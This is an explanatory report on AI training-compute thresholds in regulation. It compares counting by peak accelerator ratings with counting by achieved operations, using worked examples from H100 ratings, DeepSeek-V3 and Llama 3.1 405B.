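# Peak or Achieved Compute: What AI Training-Compute Thresholds Should Count

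## Rates, amounts and the thresholds that use them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023 governments have used it to identify models that need special oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and the company behind it must test it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Other rules apply to hardware, either a single chip or a data centre full of chips.

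An engineer can arrive at a figure like 10^25 operations in two ways. The first is to multiply the chips' maximum rate by the time they ran, which gives the most operations the run could have performed. The second is to count the operations the run did perform. Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the second figure is often half the first or less. A run can therefore exceed a threshold by the first count but not by the second.

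### Operations, accelerators and training runs

A floating-point number stores some digits and an exponent in a fixed number of bits, much like scientific notation. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU's legal definition is slightly wider. The AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, counts "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and an assignment can be as little as copying a value. Chip makers leave such copies out of their ratings.

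An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, a program feeds in data, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

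A single accelerator would take too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them with a fast network into a cluster that can work on one job. A data centre houses and powers the hardware, and may hold one or more clusters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its collection of findings *AI scaling* that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

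A training run is the job of training one model on such a cluster. For a large language model, the main part is pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make it more useful. There is disagreement about which of these stages a threshold should include. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training, while a recital of the AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This dispute is separate from the one about peak and achieved compute, since a regulator could use either measure for whichever stages it counts.

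### Why regulators count compute at all

Legislators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow. The AI Act targets "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a company can work out the number of training operations beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data, and it has to budget for the thousands of chips it will occupy for months. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer may contest this presumption, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

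Using training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability has some empirical support. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the size of its errors when it predicts data, falls fairly regularly as training compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. Practical ability has tended to rise as loss falls, though much less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

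Heim and Koessler also give practical reasons for using compute. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold does not cover universities and small firms. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute imperfectly predicts loss, which imperfectly predicts capability, which imperfectly predicts risk. They would use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and base the choice of safety measures on later tests.

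The chain looks looser in 2026 than it did when they wrote. In December Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the pre-training loss curve of Anthropic, the company where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. The same post disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, among them models that set new performance marks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits better algorithms. (Some analysts adjust for algorithms with a measure called effective compute, which has nothing to do with achieved compute despite the similar name.)

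Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic therefore still proposes a compute threshold, although it thinks compute has become a poorer guide, and the lower threshold would also need a counting method.

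### Rates and amounts

FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is a rate of computation, while FLOP is an amount. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled, which would make the rate the car's speed. Multiplying the rate by time gives the amount.

The common abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either a rate or an amount, because some writers use the "s" as a plural and others use it for "per second". Ben Sander of the chip maker AMD, in *Posts by Ben Sander*, writes "Peak FLOPs" for a rate, while Anthropic's "10^26 FLOPs" is an amount. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a legal summary of the EU's guidelines, mistakenly describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which is like giving a household's yearly electricity use in kilowatts instead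 of kilowatt-hours. *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recommends FLOP for amounts and FLOP/s for rates. It also mentions the petaflop/s-day, a unit that shows the rate and the time being multiplied. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at a steady 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Electricity is a closer comparison than cars because the power industry has standard terms for the rate a machine could reach and for how much of that rate it delivers. Megawatts (MW) measure the rate, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the amount.

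Nameplate capacity is the maximum output that the manufacturer assigns to a generator under stated conditions. The name is literal, since *Generator nameplate capacity*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), refers to a plate attached to the machine.

A power plant's capacity factor is the energy it produced over a period divided by the energy it would have produced at full capacity throughout. IEEE's explainer *Capacity factor* stresses that the result depends on which capacity is used in the denominator, since a plant's summer rating can differ from its nameplate rating.

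*How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), uses the example of a plant with a capacity of 100 MW. At full output for all 8,760 hours of a year, the plant would generate 876,000 MWh. If its meters recorded 350,400 MWh, its capacity factor for the year would be 350,400 ÷ 876,000, or 40%. In 2025, American nuclear plants averaged 91.1% and solar photovoltaic plants 24.0%, according to the EIA's *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels*, which bases its figures on summer capacity.

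An accelerator's datasheet gives its peak FLOP/s, which is much like a nameplate rating. This is the highest rate its circuits could reach in a given number format (the number of bits that encode each number). Its achieved FLOP/s is the average rate at which it performs the model's arithmetic during a real job. Utilisation is achieved FLOP/s divided by peak FLOP/s. It closely resembles a capacity factor, although the reasons for falling short of the peak are different.

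### One training run, counted twice

Suppose a developer trains a model on 2,000 accelerators for 90 days. Each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly three times that of the A100, an older accelerator from Nvidia. The cluster's peak rate is

2,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds. The most operations the run could have performed, its peak-rated count, is therefore

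2 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 7,776,000 s ≈ 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP.

Now suppose the utilisation was 40%. The operations the run performed, its achieved count, come to

0.40 × 1.56 × 10^25 ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A threshold of 10^25 lies between the two counts. The peak-rated count exceeds it by more than half, and the achieved count falls well short. A regulator who counts capacity would see this run cross the threshold on day 58. At the achieved rate, crossing it would take until day 145, but the run ended on day 90. Both counts would exceed the threshold only if utilisation were above about 64%.

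Peak and achieved compute are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler explain training compute with a single A100, whose peak is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and write that running it for a week results in 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. This figure is the peak multiplied by the number of seconds in a week, so it is correct only if the chip runs at its peak all week. At 40% utilisation, the week would yield about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP. They label the example a simplification and recommend that regulators use a different method, which starts from the model's architecture and training data.

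They also judged the exact method of measurement "not critical", because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the factor of 2.5 in the example amounts to about eight months of growth. Their view is reasonable for choosing a threshold, since the compute at which danger begins is so uncertain, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to notify the authorities. At 40% utilisation, every run with an achieved count between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26 has a peak-rated count above 10^26. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic places under 10^26 could fall in that band. If they do, a rule that doesn't specify the method would leave it unclear whether they exceed the threshold.

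### What a rule can measure

Thresholds for training runs count total operations, while rules on AI hardware use the rate at which it can perform them. Some of the confusion about "compute thresholds" comes from treating them all as one kind of rule. US export controls rate individual chips by total processing performance, which is the chip's peak rate multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, contained both kinds of threshold. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (or 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data), and owners of clusters above a certain capacity per second had a separate duty. The EU also has a second training threshold, lower than its better-known one. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, together with the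 kinds of output a model can generate, to decide whether it counts as a general-purpose model.

| What the rule measures | Unit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The rating of a chip | Peak rate × bit length | US export controls (total processing performance) |
| The rating of a cluster or data centre | FLOP/s | Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
| The operations in one model's training | FLOP | EU AI Act, 10^25; EU guidelines on general-purpose models, 10^23; California's SB 53, 10^26; model reporting under Executive Order 14110, 10^26 (revoked) |

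Comparing a limit in FLOP/s with a limit in FLOP requires a length of time. The cluster in the example has a peak of 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s whether its owner trains one model on it for 90 days, trains nine models for ten days each, or leaves it switched off. A rule about the cluster would apply equally in all three cases, but a rule about training runs would distinguish between them, since each ten-day run has a peak-rated count of only 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

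Whether a rule should use peak or achieved compute may therefore depend on which row of the table it covers. A chip awaiting an export licence has not done any work yet, and its future utilisation depends on the buyer's software and network, so an achieved figure for it would be a guess. A data centre has a record of work, but a government may care more about what the owner could do with it next month. For a finished training run, both counts exist and the developer is in a position to know them. For a planned run, the achieved count is a forecast, and if the developer derives that forecast from the hardware, it depends on an assumed utilisation. In the example, assuming 60% puts the estimate below 10^25, and assuming 65% puts it above.

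## Peak FLOP/s: how an accelerator gets its rating

The worked example used an accelerator with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to the rating of a real chip, Nvidia's H100. Manufacturers do not get such a number by running the chip and timing it. They calculate it from the design:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock speed.

A chip's clock is an electrical signal that ticks a billion or more times a second and synchronizes the circuits. The formula gives the rate the chip would reach if the clock ran at its advertised maximum speed and every arithmetic unit did as much work as it could on every tick.

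### The H100, step by step

AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers. The chip computes each entry of the result by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total. Each such step, called a multiply-add, counts as two operations. Nvidia calls the circuits that specialise in these steps tensor cores.

In its architecture paper for the H100, Nvidia lists 528 tensor cores for the main version of the chip, but describes their speed only as double that of the previous generation, the A100. *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, supplies the missing number. An A100 tensor core performs 256 multiply-adds per cycle, so an H100 core performs 512. The rate per cycle agrees with the one that Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet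 Scale*, give as engineers at Nvidia. At their clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.83 billion cycles per second, the sum is

528 × 512 × 2 = 540,672 FLOP per cycle,

540,672 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

That is 989 trillion operations per second, or 989 teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s). The architecture paper has a rounder 1,000, which Nvidia labelled as preliminary.

An H100's rating depends on the version, because Nvidia also sells the chip on a plug-in card with 456 working tensor cores and a slower clock. That card's peak is 756 TFLOP/s, about a quarter lower. The forum thread began with a user who could not reproduce that figure, partly because the card has two maximum clock speeds, 1.755 GHz for its general-purpose units and 1.62 GHz for most tensor-core work. Using the general-purpose speed in the formula gives about 819 TFLOP/s. Another user tried the formula on a workstation card,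 the RTX A6000, and got 310 TFLOP/s, twice Nvidia's rating, apparently because the tensor cores on that card do half as much per cycle. An outsider can therefore check a rating only if the manufacturer has published the right details for that exact product.

### Why one chip has several peaks

The figure of 989 TFLOP/s applies to 16-bit numbers. On the H100's final datasheet, Nvidia gives the same chip ratings from 34 TFLOP/s, for 64-bit numbers on the general-purpose units, to 3,958 TFLOP/s, for 8-bit numbers on the tensor cores. The highest rating is more than a hundred times the lowest.

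Shorter numbers account for much of the range. In one of the H100's 8-bit formats, a number has one bit for its sign, four for its exponent and three for its digits. A circuit that multiplies these numbers can be much smaller than a 16-bit one, and the same wiring can deliver twice as many numbers per cycle. Halving the bits therefore roughly doubles the rate, which takes the H100 from 989 to 1,979 TFLOP/s. This doubling doesn't raise the chip's total processing performance, the export-control rating, because the shorter bit length cancels it out. With so few digits, rounding errors can build up and reduce accuracy, so developers usually keep the sensitive steps of training in a longer format.

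The final doubling, to 3,958 TFLOP/s, comes from structured sparsity. If two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero, the tensor cores can skip them and finish in half the time. Nvidia rates the chip as though it had done the skipped work. The architecture paper calls these figures "effective" TFLOPS, and the datasheet marks them with an asterisk. Language-model training ordinarily uses dense arithmetic, which skips no values, so the starred figures overstate the peak for training by a factor of two. They are also easy to misread, because 1,979 TFLOP/s is both the H100's starred 16-bit rating and its dense peak for 8-bit numbers.

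In its architecture paper, Nvidia rates a group of 256 H100s at one exaFLOP (10^18 operations per second) of "FP8 sparse AI compute". The dense 16-bit peak of the same 256 chips is 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a quarter as much. A limit on clusters set at 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s would cover the group only if it used the sparse FP8 figure.

More recent accelerators add 4-bit formats. AMD rates its 2025 MI355X chip at 2.5 petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, 5.0 for 8-bit and 10 for 4-bit, according to *ZYFA* (2026), a study of the chip's speed. The MI355X has 256 compute units and a rated clock of 2.4 GHz, so each unit performs about 4,100 16-bit operations per cycle at the rated speed. The equivalent block of an H100, with four tensor cores, performs 4,096. The newer chip's higher 16-bit rating therefore comes from having nearly twice as many blocks and a faster clock.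 Its 4-bit rating is four times its 16-bit rating purely because the numbers are shorter.

### Why pure matrix multiplication falls short

Engineers designed these chips for matrix multiplication, so it should come closer to the peak than anything else in a training run. The tests in *ZYFA* were even more favourable because they ran loops of bare multiplication instructions on every compute unit of an MI355X for about two and a half seconds.

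| Number format | Rated peak (PFLOP/s) | Sustained rate (PFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 1.79–1.99 | 72–80% |
| 8-bit | 5.0 | 4.34–4.60 | 87–92% |
| 4-bit | 10 | 7.86 | 79% |

The arithmetic units completed the full number of operations on every cycle, so the entire shortfall came from the clock, which ran at 1.71 to 1.92 GHz instead of 2.4 GHz in the 16-bit tests. It is less clear why the clock ran slower, but the chip's 1,400-watt limit was not the cause, because the chip drew less than that throughout. A synthetic loop modelled on attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, reached only 3.03 PFLOP/s in 8-bit format, or about 61% of the peak.

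On Nvidia's B200, the power limit does bind. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, studied large matrix multiplications that kept the tensor cores busy for about 95% of cycles. Judged by cycles alone, the chip was almost at its peak. But it also reached its limit of about 1,000 watts, and its control software responded by lowering the clock speed and the voltage until the power draw fitted. Under such a cap, the running time is roughly the energy the job needs divided by the permitted power:

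time ≈ energy ÷ power cap.

Anything that uses energy then slows the chip down, even if no arithmetic unit has to wait for it. Moving data between memory and the tensor cores took 17.9% of the energy in one 8-bit multiplication, although the chip did all of it in the background. Liu and colleagues rewrote the program to move less data. Compared with the best version in Nvidia's library, theirs needed 0.6% more cycles but used 5.6% less energy and ran 5.19% faster.

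*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a similar effect on the B300, the B200's successor. In a stress test that varied the shape of the matrices, the power limiter was active almost all the time. The median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz and the median throughput from 1,366 to 1,163 TFLOP/s. A single B300 can thus have quite different practical maximums for two matrix-multiplication jobs in the same format.

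Software also accounts for some of the gap. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) found that matrix multiplications on several Nvidia chips reached at least half of the datasheet peak in nearly every format. The exception was 4-bit arithmetic on the B300, which stayed under a third of peak with one software library and reached 48% to 52% with another. The 4-bit peak is itself uncertain because it came from a figure for a whole rack of chips.

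The matrices' dimensions also have to suit the hardware. A GPU computes a result in rectangular tiles of fixed size and fills any incomplete tile with zeros, which it multiplies like other numbers. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix requires 2MNK operations, but Pedersen and colleagues counted more on the hardware. The excess averaged 2% to 3% for large matrices of convenient sizes and never went above about 9%, but it could exceed 50% for small ones. The chip performs these extra operations even though they contribute nothing to the model, so the total for "the operations performed" can differ slightly depending on whether one counts them on the chip or calculates them from the matrix dimensions.

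The V100, the first Nvidia chip with tensor cores, also fell short of its rated peak. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2018) measured 90.2% of the card's theoretical 16-bit rate. The test ran at the maximum clock, so a lower clock speed doesn't explain the gap. Across all these tests, plain matrix multiplication mostly reached between half and nine-tenths of the rated peak. A training run does much more than multiply matrices, so its utilisation has a practical ceiling well below 100%.

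### A calculated peak and a benchmark score

A chip's rating could instead come from a standard test. Supercomputing has used both methods for decades. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists two rates for each machine. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, calculated much like the H100's. Rmax is the rate the machine reached on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. TOP500 ranks machines by Rmax.

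LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with an Rmax of 2,198 PFLOP/s and an Rpeak of 2,736 PFLOP/s, so it reached 80% of its peak. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (蔺, 2026) reports that it kept first place in November with the same score. The American machine El Capitan is second, with an Rmax of 1,809 PFLOP/s and an Rpeak of 2,821 PFLOP/s in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) list, a ratio of 64%. El Capitan would be ahead of LineShine if the machines were ranked by theoretical peak.

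A benchmark score measures performance on only one task. LineShine also came first on another benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, but its score of 22 PFLOP/s was less than 1% of its peak. The score is low because the matrices in that test are mostly zeros, and the processors spend their time fetching scattered numbers from memory. Scores can also exceed the peak. El Capitan reached 16,700 PFLOP/s on a mixed-precision version of Linpack, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). This is almost six times its Rpeak, which is possible because the test allows shorter number formats and Rpeak refers to 64-bit arithmetic.

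Rpeak also depends on the clock rate chosen to calculate it. TOP500 uses the processor's advertised rate, and advises readers who want to judge efficiency to allow for the faster "turbo" rate where a machine uses one. Nvidia's A100 has a base clock of 1,095 megahertz and a maximum of 1,410. Using the base clock instead of the maximum would lower its theoretical peak by 22% and make the same benchmark result look 29% more efficient.

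For a regulator, the main difference is that anyone with a chip's design details can calculate its peak, even before the chip is in use, whereas a benchmark requires an installed machine and an owner who wants a high score. Supercomputer centres tune their machines for months to climb the TOP500. A company hoping to stay below a legal limit would have the opposite incentive, and could easily lower its score by running the benchmark badly.

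### DeepSeek-V3: one run on both sides of 10^25

The choice of number format can decide whether a real training run exceeds a threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language model V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is useful here because it discloses both the chip time and the size of the job. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about 1.004 × 10^10 chip-seconds. If the H800's tensor cores have the same peak as the H100's, the peak-rated count is

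1.004 × 10^10 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

at the 16-bit rating. At the 8-bit rating it doubles, to 2.0 × 10^25.

The model's own arithmetic can be estimated without any reference to the hardware. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each active parameter takes part in one multiply-add when the model processes a token, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much again, which makes six in all:

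6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This shortcut leaves out some of the attention computation and covers only pre-training, which used about 96% of the GPU-hours. So the true total is somewhat higher, though still far below 10^25.

| What one counts | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's arithmetic in pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Chip time at the 16-bit peak | 9.9 × 10^24 | No, by less than 1% |
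| Chip time at the 8-bit peak | 2.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Chip time at the 8-bit peak with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The last row shows a mistake that a hurried reader of the datasheet could make. The two rows above it are harder to choose between, because DeepSeek trained V3 in mixed precision, with some of the arithmetic in 8-bit format and the rest in longer ones. One option is a blended peak, weighted by how many operations used each format. If a fraction f of the operations runs at the doubled rate and the rest at the 16-bit rate, the shortest possible time falls to 1 − f/2 of its 16-bit value, and the peak rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f/2). The 16-bit count is so close to the threshold that an f of about 1.4% would cross it. DeepSeek surely used more 8-bit arithmetic than that, so a peak-rated count that accounted for the formats would put V3 above 10^25. A rule based on peak capacity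 would need a method for treating such mixtures, and developers would need records of which operations used which format.

The format also affects how efficient the run looks. The model's arithmetic averaged about 343 TFLOP/s per chip over the pre-training hours, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak.

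## Utilisation: how much of the peak a training run achieves

The 35% and 17% calculated for DeepSeek-V3 are both values of model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the usual measure of how well a training run uses its hardware. Google researchers introduced MFU in 2022, when they described their language model PaLM. It divides the arithmetic that training the model mathematically requires by the most the chips could have done in the same time:

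MFU = operations the model requires ÷ (chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip).

The denominator of MFU is the peak-rated count, so multiplying a run's peak-rated count by its MFU gives the number of operations the model itself requires, which is usually close to the achieved count. During a run, engineers tend to calculate MFU from training speed. They multiply tokens per second by the operations each token requires, then divide by the combined peak rate of all the chips.

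### Six operations per parameter per token

The numerator usually starts from the shortcut in the DeepSeek-V3 example:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the figure of six operations per parameter per token by going through a language model's operations one by one. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in during the forward pass, when the model reads a token and predicts the next one.

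The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, it does two of the same size, which account for the other four operations. One computes the adjustments to that layer's parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer.

The shortcut leaves out attention, because the cost of relating each token to the others depends on the length of the text and not only on the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this cost since their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. Google's formula for MFU includes it. As given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), the formula is

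operations per token = 6N + 12LdT,

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and T the length of the text in tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 8% to its arithmetic. For texts of 131,072 tokens, the longest in its training, the attention term is larger than the parameter term.

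*From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) uses 6 instead of 12 because it counts only one of the two matrix multiplications in attention. Two careful engineers can therefore report different MFU values for the same run, with a difference of a few per cent for ordinary texts and much more for very long ones.

### Repeated work and busy chips

Chips sometimes do more arithmetic than the model needs, mostly to save memory. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, and a large model produces more of these than its chips can hold. Developers can discard them and recalculate them later. Discarding nearly all of them requires a second forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

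Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes this repeated work, which MFU leaves out. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports an MFU of 42.1% for a model with 530 billion parameters, tested at Nvidia on 2,240 A100s with full recomputation. The chips were doing about a third more arithmetic than MFU counts, so the HFU must have been around 56%.

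Korthikanti and colleagues then changed how they split the work between chips, and recomputed only the parts of attention that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. The MFU rose to 54.2%, although the chips were calculating at about the same rate as before. In the slower version, a quarter of the arithmetic had been repetition, so a threshold that counted every operation the chips performed would give it a total about a third higher, for the same model trained on the same data.

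Data-centre operators more often see a different number, the "GPU utilization" percentage displayed by monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi. It shows how busy the chip is, whatever the chip is doing. *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (Smolaks, 2025), a note for the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, points out that this percentage can reach 100% while the chip does no computation, because moving data in and out of memory also counts. It can also stay high while MFU falls if memory limits the chip's speed, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes.

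A run with an MFU of 40% can easily show close to 100% on such a tool. Multiplying the run's peak-rated count by the tool's percentage would then overstate the arithmetic it performed by a factor of about 2.5. An auditor who asks a data centre for its "utilisation" should therefore specify which kind.

### Where the rest of the peak goes

Even plain matrix multiplication runs below the rated peak, and the remaining losses come from everything else a training run involves.

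Memory is one bottleneck. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, and at its 16-bit peak it could perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Multiplying large matrices uses each number many times, so the tensor cores can stay busy. Simpler steps, such as adding two lists of numbers or rescaling the values in a layer, use each number only once or twice. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in one common type of language-model layer. The other 0.2% of operations take up much more than 0.2% of the time, because the chip is idle for most of that time while data is read from memory.

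Communication between chips lowers utilisation further. No single chip can hold a large model, so developers divide the model among several chips and then run many copies of the divided model on different texts. Chips that share a layer have to combine their partial results several times as each text passes through, and the copies have to average their adjustments at the end of every step. Good software does much of this communication while the tensor cores work on something else.

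*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 10% to 15% for the loss on 64 GPUs with one common way of dividing a model. It adds that scattering a 512-GPU job randomly around a cluster can make it two to three times slower. Korthikanti and colleagues measured the effect of going from one copy of their 530-billion-parameter model to eight. The time per step rose from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds, and the MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2%.

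Chips also wait in pipelines. In this arrangement, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results on to the next group, as on an assembly line. The later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and a similar gap opens at the end of the batch. To shorten these gaps, developers cut each batch into smaller pieces called micro-batches. In a simple pipeline with P groups of chips and M micro-batches,

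idle time ÷ working time = (P − 1) ÷ M.

With four groups and 16 micro-batches, the chips' idle time equals 3/16, or 19%, of their working time. Doubling the number of micro-batches would halve the idle time but enlarge the batch, and beyond a certain size, larger batches contribute little extra learning per token. Meta faced this constraint when training Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when the company moved from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model received 16 texts per step instead of 32. The MFU fell from 43% to 41%, which Meta attributes to the fewer texts per copy.

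Finally, hardware failures interrupt training. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of the same run. It had planned 47 of them, and the other 419 came about once every three hours. All the chips advance together, so one faulty GPU can stop the entire job, which then has to restart from its last saved copy. A slow chip can hold up thousands of others and is harder to find than a failed one. Midday heat also led the GPUs to adjust their clocks, and throughput varied by 1% to 2% over the day. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

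How much of a cluster's capacity gets used over a year also depends on the time between jobs. Smolaks cites an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that GPU servers do useful work 75% to 85% of the time. Smolaks's own figure for the MFU of well-optimised models is 35% to 45%. Together, these figures imply that a cluster delivers roughly 26% to 38% of its peak over the year, the closest equivalent to a power plant's capacity factor.

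### Llama 3.1 405B on both sides of 10^26

Meta has published enough about this model to calculate both counts. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta gives the same total. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the largest. At the 16-bit peak, the format in which Meta reports the run's utilisation, the peak-rated count is

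3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26, was still in force when Meta released the model in July 2024. The achieved count is well under half of that threshold, while the peak-rated count exceeds it by about 10%. Both counts are above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Dividing one count by the other gives a utilisation of about 35%, although Meta reports an MFU of 38% to 43%. A difference in running times accounts for most of the gap. On 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million GPU-hours would last 78 days. Meta reports that each GPU averaged 400 TFLOP/s at this scale, and at that speed 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 67 days.

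Attention accounts for about half of the missing 11 days. Meta cites Google's definition of MFU, which includes attention, but the total of 3.8 × 10^25 matches the shortcut that omits it. Adding attention for texts of 8,192 tokens raises the total to 4.1 × 10^25 and the running time to between 72 and 73 days. An NVIDIA benchmarking guide supports this correction, as its figure for the model's arithmetic on one such text is 9% higher than the shortcut's.

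That leaves about six days, or 7% to 8% of the total, which fits Meta's statement that it lost less than a tenth of the time to interruptions. Meta's MFU describes the speed while training is under way, but the GPU-hour total presumably includes time when a job has crashed. The match is only approximate because Meta used fewer chips for part of the run and longer texts for another part, and the model card leaves it unclear whether the GPU-hours include fine-tuning.

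Lost time can also affect whether a run crosses the threshold. If Meta's effective training time had been exactly 90% and a rule excluded the other 10%, the peak-rated count would be 9.9 × 10^25, just under 10^26. A rule based on capacity would need to define both which hours count and which number format to use.

### Newer chips, mixtures of experts and shorter numbers

The range often quoted for the utilisation of large training runs, 20% to 60%, is an estimate from 2022. Developers then mostly trained on A100s or similar chips, in 16-bit formats, and used all of a model's parameters for every token. The best results of Korthikanti and colleagues, from 41.5% to 56.3%, are from the same period. The chips, models and number formats have all changed since then.

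Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts. Much of the network in such a model is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. MFU normally counts only the parameters that a token uses, as in the benchmark suite *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026). But the chips still have to store all the experts and send tokens to and from them, and if the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, the chips that hold the less-used experts have to wait. A mixture of experts therefore tends to have a lower MFU than a conventional model on the same hardware.

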